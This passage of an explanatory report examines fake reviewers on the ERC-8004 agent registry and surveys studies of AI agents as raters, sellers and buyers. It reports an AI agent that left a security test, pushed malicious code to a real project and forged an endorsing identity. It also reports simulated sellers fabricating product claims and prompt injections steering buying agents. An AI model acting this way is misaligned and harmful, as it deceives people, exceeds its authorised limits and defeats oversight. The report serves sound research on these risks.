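| Feedback flagged | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no feedback | 247 (15.8%) | 3,356 (77.9%) | 24,822 (86.8%) |

On Base, 92.6% of the feedback that claimed proof of payment came from flagged reviewers, the same share as for feedback with no evidence. The registry doesn't verify the claim, so a reviewer can enter anything.

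A shared funder doesn't prove that reviewers are fake. A company may fund accounts for its staff, and a platform may give each new user enough currency to get started. According to Singh, one advantage of ERC-8004 is that services can cover the fees for their users' reviews. A service that did this by sending users currency would look the same as an operator funding its own fake reviewers.

Cryptocurrency exchanges could cause more mistakes. Many people get their first currency by withdrawing it from an exchange, which may pay thousands of unrelated customers from one account. Xiong and colleagues excluded funders that were smart contracts (programs on the blockchain), but an exchange's withdrawal account is often an ordinary account. Tracing payments back through several accounts makes it more likely that strangers end up in one group. The researchers call the groups "candidate" campaigns,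 and the flagged shares are best read as estimates of shared funding.

The method can also miss fake accounts if an operator withdraws the money for each one from a different exchange or sends it through a smart contract. On Base, somebody used a contract to fund 80 reviewer accounts. Each gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of the accounts never made another transaction. This is one of the clearest cases in the study, but the flagged shares leave out accounts funded this way.

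Reviewers' behavior is therefore important evidence. On Ethereum, nine reviewers who shared a funder wrote 90 records about three agents, and 89% of the scores were 100. Flagged feedback there was most common among agents that offered a service, affecting 81% of those with ratings. When such an agent also had unflagged feedback, removing the flagged records typically lowered its score by about 16 points. We would expect this if sellers were promoting themselves.

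The pattern on BSC was different. Twenty reviewers with one funder wrote 21,863 records, about three quarters of all feedback on the chain, and 73% of their scores were 70. Someone buying feedback for their own agent would probably want a higher score. When agents on BSC had other feedback, removing the flagged records typically raised their scores by about nine points. On Base, 41% of the agents with feedback had no link to a registration file, so a buyer couldn't have found them through the registry. Software that went through the list of agents probably wrote much of this feedback.

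Much of the flagged feedback may therefore be automated noise rather than an attempt to cheat buyers, but that doesn't make it any more useful to them. Even if half of the flagged feedback on Base came from honest, unconnected reviewers, 46% of the chain's feedback would remain suspect.

### Who should filter the feedback?

The standard's designers never intended buyers to rely on a plain average of everyone's ratings. The later draft on Ethereum's site warns that fake reviewers can inflate such an average, and says, "We expect many players to build reputation systems". The registry would supply public records in a common format, and outside services would decide which reviewers to believe. The deployed summary function runs only if the caller names the reviewers to include.

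There are good reasons not to have a single official score. According to Singh, people discussing the proposal feared that such a score would encourage gaming and give too much power to whoever controlled it. Buyers also need different things from a score, and even one buyer, such as the tile company, needs different things for labels and for contracts.

Outside services now exist, including Quicknode's public explorer, which computes a score from 0 to 100. It ignores values outside that range, uses only certain tags and gives less weight to reviewers whose accounts have little history. Quicknode publishes the formula, so anyone can check a score. The weak point is account history, which patient operators can build up, just as they can build up account age on GitHub.

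Xiong and colleagues reply that filtering can't repair the records. The services that were supposed to rate the reviewers had not developed by the time of the study, tags don't have fixed meanings, and any outside scorer has to start from the same unsupported feedback. The last point is the strongest, because a scorer can discard a suspicious review but can't find out afterwards whether Calder hired Tarn if nobody recorded it. On Base, a buyer who discarded all the flagged feedback would have none left for most rated agents.

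The researchers sent their findings to the standard's proposers and revised the paper after hearing back. They make six recommendations:

| Recommendation | Problem it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Define one test for whether an agent is live, and hide those that fail | Placeholders | A live agent may still be bad or dishonest |
| Give each tag a unit, a range and a direction, and define one overall rating | Scores that can't be compared | Reviewers can lie on the right scale |
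| Use a median or trimmed average, and limit what each reviewer contributes | Extreme values and repeated reviews | Many fakes can each give a plausible score |
| Require a payment or a confirmed task behind each review | Reviews of jobs that never took place | An operator can pay its own agent |
| Make influence cost more as the value at stake grows | Attacks for a fraction of a cent | Somebody has to judge disputes over stakes |
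| Group reviewers by funder or verified identity, and cap each group | One operator with many accounts | Attackers can use separate funders, and honest users may share one |

Xiong and colleagues haven't built or tested these changes. The first two would probably be the easiest to adopt, since they require little from honest users. The third would help less than it seems to. If an agent has eight ratings of exactly 80, eight ratings of 100 bring both the median and the average to 90. A median limits the effect of one absurd rating, but an attacker on Base can still buy the eight plausible ones for about two cents.

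Requiring reviewers to pay for a service first wouldn't stop an operator from paying its own agent, and the registry would need another way to accept feedback on free services. As a first step, Xiong and colleagues suggest showing separate counts of reviews with and without evidence, which would let buyers choose which to rely on without blocking anyone's feedback.

For the sixth recommendation, verified identities would be much harder to evade than funding groups, because an attacker who knows the rule can fund each account separately. The researchers would also extend the ban on self-rating to every account in the owner's funding group. But if Tarn and its customers had all withdrawn their first currency from the same exchange, the registry could wrongly group them and reject every genuine review that Tarn received.

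Another proposal is to combine an agent's records from different blockchains. At present, an agent with good reviews on Base has no reputation when it joins another chain. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* would let an owner link its registrations on several chains by signing a statement with the key that controls them. Xiong and colleagues compared 159 agents that had feedback on both BSC and Base and found no correlation between their scores on the two chains. They want each chain to fix its own feedback before anyone combines the records, because otherwise an attacker could buy positive feedback on Base for a quarter of a cent and use it on Ethereum, where the same feedback costs twenty times as much.

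## How AI agents behave as raters, endorsers and forgers

Registry records seldom show whether a person or an AI agent wrote the feedback. Tests and simulations are better evidence of how agents behave when they rate, endorse or deceive, and one test accidentally reached real people.

### A forged reviewer in a security test

In July 2026 an AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 invented a second reviewer to vouch for its own malicious code. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had set the agent a security challenge on a simulated computer network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how the agent instead submitted the code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. Willison quotes AISI's technical report as saying that one account was "masquerading as another human user" who endorsed the change. The maintainer refused the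 code. A member of the public suspected it was malicious and examined it safely in an isolated environment.

AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Most of the 19 were part of one long effort by a single agent. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine affected runs among the 43 with Mythos 5. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

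The conditions were unusual because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules, though agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. We therefore can't infer from this test how often an ordinary purchasing agent would forge an endorsement. But this agent invented an endorser when it needed a person's approval to reach its goal, even though nobody had told it to deceive anyone.

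One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found the accounts and used them. A registry would have recorded several agents, acting in turn, as one continuous identity.

AISI and Anthropic each published a further analysis in October. AISI (2026) wanted to know why the model had ignored its limits, since people increasingly give models long tasks without supervision. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the challenge in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results, though the problems were most prominent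 in Mythos 5. Anthropic called the original conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

Anthropic and AISI both found that newer models misbehaved much less, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic suggested that better training may have helped, but AISI couldn't rule out that the newer models were more careful because they recognised a test. The improvement isn't universal. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that this OpenAI model also created fake identities, and that it took unsanctioned attack actions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

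The forged endorsement failed because people read the code. The tile company can't check a Polish contract that way, so the same trick would be more likely to fool it. Counting endorsements by principal would have exposed the second account only if somebody had traced both accounts to AISI's test.

### Sellers who were asked about the last day

In the simulated markets that follow, language models play the buyers and sellers. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, play ten sellers and ten buyers for ten rounds, and ran each version of the market five times. Prices were fixed, and buyers learned a product's quality only after paying:

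| What the seller does | Seller's profit per item | Buyer's gain per item |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a good product and says so | $4 | $4 |
| Makes a poor product and says so | $1 | $1 |
| Sells a poor product as a good one | $6 | −$4 |

In one version, buyers could only leave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In the other, a seller could also stake $8 on its claim that a product was good. A cheated buyer could pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the stake.

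In an interview each round, Lei and colleagues asked the sellers to imagine that the market was about to close and delete their reputations, and to choose between selling poor products for maximum profit and staying honest. Every seller chose profit every time, which the paper reports as a plan to exploit the end of the market. The sellers had already been told that profit was their sole objective, so their answers mainly show that GPT-4o can work out why reputation stops mattering when a market is about to close.

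Sellers also answered a hypothetical question in which they had many bad ratings because of past fraud, and 63% chose to return under a clean identity. The question about building a reputation by cutting prices is harder to interpret, because sellers in this market couldn't set prices.

Their actual sales were more honest than their answers about the last day:

| Average per run | Ratings only | Ratings and stakes |
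|---|---|---|
| Items sold | 357.0 | 461.6 |
| Poor items sold as good | 45.8 (13%) | 14.0 (3%) |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

When sellers restrained only by ratings decided to cheat, they wrote about deception more often in their reasoning in the last three rounds than in earlier rounds. The interviews may therefore reflect a real tendency, but the sellers cheated far less over the whole game than the interviews suggested.

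The experiment also couldn't test whether reputation restrains sellers. Buyers had $600 to spend in each round and bought everything on offer, which cost at most $270 in total. A bad rating therefore didn't reduce a seller's sales, and cheating was the most profitable choice in every round. Yet 87% of sales in the market with only ratings were honest. GPT-4o may tend to be honest in general, or the sellers may have believed their instructions, which said that a higher rating might attract more buyers.

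Selling a poor product as a good one earned $2 more than honestly selling a good one, so by the earlier formula, an $8 stake should deter cheating once buyers challenge more than a quarter of false claims. But sellers could also cheat without offering a stake, and buyers would still have bought the product. Most sellers didn't do this, so again, calculation alone can't explain their honesty.

The researchers also ran both markets with messages about financial trouble. Stakes ended the cheating when the message was about higher platform fees. After news of a price war, sellers with stakes made 8.0 false sales per run, compared with 9.8 under ratings alone. The counts varied so much across the five runs that this small difference is only weak evidence that stakes reduced cheating.

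A challenge in this market always produced the right answer, so the same stake would deter less where quality is open to dispute, as with Tarn's translations. The seller also staked money on its own claim, so the question of whether a third party is competent to endorse it did not arise.

### Merchants who invented product features

*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a larger market built from the catalogues of 3,350 real brands. Four models wrote product listings as competing merchants. Each saw its rivals' listings and some of the product's true features, and the researchers measured what share of the features it added were false.

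Under competitive pressure, the models invented between 63% and 80% of the added features despite being instructed to be honest. Yang and colleagues tried six wordings of the instruction. Only the one that described the penalty for a loss of reputation helped much, and only with two of the models. Even with this warning, GPT-4.1-mini invented 48% of the added features and Gemini 2.5 Flash 43% when told to win at all costs.

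The platform in this simulation can't check whether a feature is real. It sees only complaints, some of which are mistaken. Yang and colleagues propose lowering a seller's reputation by

penalty = *c* (1 + *λr*) × max(0, *D* − *τ*),

where *D* is the share of customers who complain, *r* is the seller's reputation between 0 and 1, and *c* sets the overall severity. The allowance *τ*, about 7.5% here, covers mistaken complaints. With *λ* at 3.6, a seller with a perfect reputation loses 4.6 times as much for the same complaints as a seller with none, because the researchers assume that customers scrutinise trusted sellers less.

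Suppose 6% of an honest seller's customers complain by mistake, and 17.5% of a dishonest seller's do. The honest seller loses nothing. The rule penalizes the dishonest seller for the ten points above the allowance, so it loses 0.46*c* if its reputation was perfect. In the simulation, honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, but only 91% under a flat penalty on every complaint. The platform would still have to guess how much less closely customers check a trusted seller, because Yang and colleagues assumed that figure instead of measuring it.

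The penalty protected buyers by moving sales away from merchants with low ratings, but by itself it hardly changed what the merchants wrote. They became more honest when the software added a short note after each fall in reputation, reminding them to watch their reputation and sales and to reconsider anything that might have reduced them. When the software kept the note in memory, the fabrication rate fell to 20% for Llama 3.3 and 16% for Gemma 3, the two models that had fabricated the most. A neutral note at the same moments had no effect.

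Yang and colleagues conclude that the merchants became honest out of self-interest. But no group received the specific note without also facing the penalty, so some of the effect may come from the note's wording. The result also reveals a weakness in economic models of reputation, which assume that a seller who loses business works out why. Operators can add such a note to protect their agents' reputations, but they have no reason to if they profit from false listings.

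The merchants' reasoning was a poor predictor of their behaviour. When their instructions explained in every round how false claims would reduce their sales, they wrote about correcting themselves in 27% to 69% of rounds, but about half of the features they added were still false. Similarly, Mythos 5 said that an attack would harm people and then attacked, while GPT-4o's sellers behaved better than their answers about the last day suggested. Interviews like these can show which temptations a model recognises, and so what a marketplace ought to test, but they can't replace records of what agents sold and delivered.

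### Customers who couldn't judge the work

Economists call a service a credence good if the buyer can't easily tell, even after delivery, whether it was done properly. A translation from Polish is one for a buyer who doesn't read Polish. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, studied markets for such goods using GPT-5.1 agents. Four experts served four customers for 16 rounds. In each round, a customer had either a big or a small problem, with equal probability. A treatment that cost the expert $2 solved only small problems, and one that cost $6 solved both. A solved problem was worth $10 to the customer. Customers could also stay out of the market and receive $1.60.

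In half of the markets, the experts kept the same names, so customers could remember how each had treated them. In the other half, the names changed between rounds. Customers couldn't share their experiences in either case. Erlei and Meub ran 15 markets of each kind and added up what the four customers earned:

| What the experts' instructions said | Names changed | Names stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
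| Maximise your own payoff | $160 | $55 |
| Nothing about objectives | $103 | $184 |

The customers would have earned $102 by staying out of the market. Reputation therefore helped them considerably when the experts had no stated objective, but harmed them when the experts were told to maximise their own payoff.

The self-interested experts planned to give the cheap treatment for nearly every big problem, whether or not customers could recognise them. Customers focused more on prices than on incentives, and kept returning to experts who had cost them money as long as the price looked low. The experts without a stated objective were also mostly dishonest, but they planned to undertreat about six percentage points less often when customers could recognise them, which was enough to leave customers better off.

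One sentence in the experts' instructions, telling them to care only about fairness between themselves and the customer, affected their behavior more than reputation did. Experts given that instruction rarely undertreated anyone, but they often sold the expensive treatment to customers who didn't need it. A stranger can't see an agent's instructions, so the tile company couldn't use this to choose a translator unless a hardware attestation covered the translator's instructions.

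These customers had no endorsements to consult. A warning from another customer might have protected them, but those that overlooked their own losses might also have overlooked the warning.

### When gossip sustained cooperation

In 2025, Siyue Ren and colleagues presented RepuNet, which was designed to keep cooperation from collapsing among agents that run on language models. Agents in RepuNet judge one another from direct dealings and gossip, then decide whom to keep dealing with. In the researchers' test games, cooperation lasted, cooperative agents formed clusters, and agents that exploited others became isolated.

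RepuNet's agents also preferred sharing good news about each other to sharing bad news. If agents in a real market did the same, a buyer would learn little from praise alone and would need to know how many customers had said nothing, as with the missing ratings on eBay.

In 2024 Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes tested models in a donor game. One agent decided how much of its money to give another, and the recipient got twice that amount. The donor could see how the recipient had behaved towards earlier partners, so a generous agent might receive more later. After each generation, the most successful agents survived and newcomers could learn from their strategies. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more generous over ten generations, though their results varied between runs. Groups of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash agents did not become more generous.

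Reputation could work better in the donor game and RepuNet than in the other markets because the record was accurate, generous acts were easy to tell from selfish ones, and a bad reputation had consequences. In Lei and colleagues' market, a bad reputation had no consequences, and Erlei and Meub's customers made poor use of what they knew. The results from the two games show that some models respond sensibly to an accurate reputation. But the agents couldn't create fake partners to praise them, so it is still unclear whether the models would notice a false reputation.

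### How buying agents respond to fake signals

Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market that Gagan Bansal and colleagues released in 2025, tested this more directly. Agents in it search for businesses, compare offers and pay. In some tests, one business tried to manipulate the customers' agents with invented awards, false claims of popularity or frightening stories about its rivals. In others, the business used prompt injection, hiding instructions in text so that the agent reading it would follow them as if they came from its own user.

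Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attempt at manipulation, and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted all but the strongest prompt injections. Under prompt injection, GPT-4o and two smaller models, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-4b, sent all their payments to the manipulator. Fake credentials and false claims of popularity also swayed the two smaller models. These models are now at least a year old, so their ranking matters less than the differences between them, because a fake credential that fails against one buyer may work well on another.

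Every model in the Microsoft study also tended to accept the first offer it received. Answering quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that better quality did. A buyer that stops at the first acceptable offer doesn't compare endorsements, however well the registry weights them.

Genuine-looking badges can influence stronger models too. In a mock online shop, Amine Allouah, Omar Besbes and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned positions, prices, ratings and badges to products. AI shoppers chose a product more often when it had the platform's endorsement and less often when it was labelled "sponsored". The endorsement was unrelated to quality in this experiment, but an agent would have good reason to trust it in a shop that awarded it carefully.

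Yang and colleagues tested whether models acting as buyers could spot false features from the text of a listing. They showed the models two listings for the same product, one honest and one with invented features. GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the false listing at least 95% of the time, and Llama 3.3 almost always did. Gemma 3 chose it 80% of the time when it had one false feature and more often when it had several. The models had no receipts, ratings or other evidence, so it was reasonable to choose the listing that seemed to offer more. The test shows that a capable model can't detect a plausible lie from the wording alone.

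The text of an endorsement is also risky because it can carry a prompt injection. Suppose Northgate receives an endorsement with a long comment, and a hidden sentence in that comment tells any purchasing agent to ignore the other offers. The signature would be valid, and reading the comment would be enough to expose the buyer. During AISI's test, an agent planted hidden instructions where it expected other AI systems to find them. A safer design would give the purchasing agent only fixed fields, such as the date, the type of work and the result. A separate program with no power to spend money could read the comments.

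### Ten endorsements from one model

An honest endorsement can also add almost no new evidence. Suppose ten law firms with different owners each hire Tarn to translate a contract, and each firm has its own agent check the result. All ten agents run on the same model. If that model tends to overlook a mistranslated liability clause, all ten agents may approve a translation with that mistake, and counting endorsements by principal would still give ten.

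Let each judgement miss the true quality by an error with variance 1, and let *ρ* be the correlation between any two errors. The average of *n* judgements then has an error variance of

[*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)*ρ*] / *n*² = *ρ* + (1 − *ρ*) / *n*.

The first form adds up the *n* separate variances and the overlap between every pair of judgements, then divides by *n*² because of the averaging. If the errors are independent, *ρ* is zero and ten judgements leave a variance of 0.1. With a correlation of 0.8, they leave 0.8 + 0.2 / 10 = 0.82. The ten endorsements are then worth about as much as 1.2 independent ones. More endorsements hardly help, because the variance can never fall below 0.8:

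| Judgements | Correlation of errors | Variance of the average |
|---|---|---|
| One | – | 1.00 |
| Ten | 0 | 0.10 |
| Ten | 0.8 | 0.82 |
| One thousand | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Two, from different models | 0.3 | 0.65 |

In this example, two judges whose errors are less similar are more useful than a thousand copies of one judge. The correlations are invented, and real ones would depend on the models and the task.

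There is good evidence that real models share errors. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in 2025. On one set of test results, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question had four options and the models erred at random, they would agree a third of the time. Models from the same developer had more similar errors, but so did larger and more accurate models, even when different companies had made them. Choosing endorsers from several developers should therefore help, though perhaps less than one might expect.

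Models may also favour work that resembles their own. Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found in 2024 that models scored their own summaries above others that people considered equally good. The preference was stronger in models better at recognising their own writing. Shashwat Goel and colleagues (2025) found that models acting as judges favoured other models that made similar mistakes. If Tarn and its endorsers run on the same model, the endorsers may rate its phrasing too highly and miss errors they would have made themselves.

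Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues (2025) used questions with known answers and found that strong models often preferred their own responses because those responses were correct. When strong models were wrong, however, they were more likely than weaker models to keep preferring their own answers. A buyer who can't check an answer therefore can't tell whether a model prefers it because it is correct.

Errors shared by copies of a model affect their judgements of quality more than their reports of delivery. If ten copies each report that a different translation arrived on time, a buyer that trusts their operators can treat the reports as ten separate facts. The copies' opinions of the translations deserve much less weight. An endorsement should therefore record delivery and quality separately and name the model that made each judgement.

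Dishonest sellers can exploit errors that raters share, without creating fake identities. If most law firms check translations with the same public model, Northgate can run that model privately and adjust its cheap translations until they pass. Real firms would then sincerely endorse Northgate, and neither identity checks nor stakes against lying would prevent this.

A marketplace could check for shared blind spots by planting mistakes in sample contracts, such as a wrong delivery date or a missing "not", and recording which ones each judge misses. Judges that miss the same mistakes would share one vote on that kind of work. The marketplace would have to keep the samples secret and replace them regularly, or Northgate could learn to avoid only the planted mistakes.
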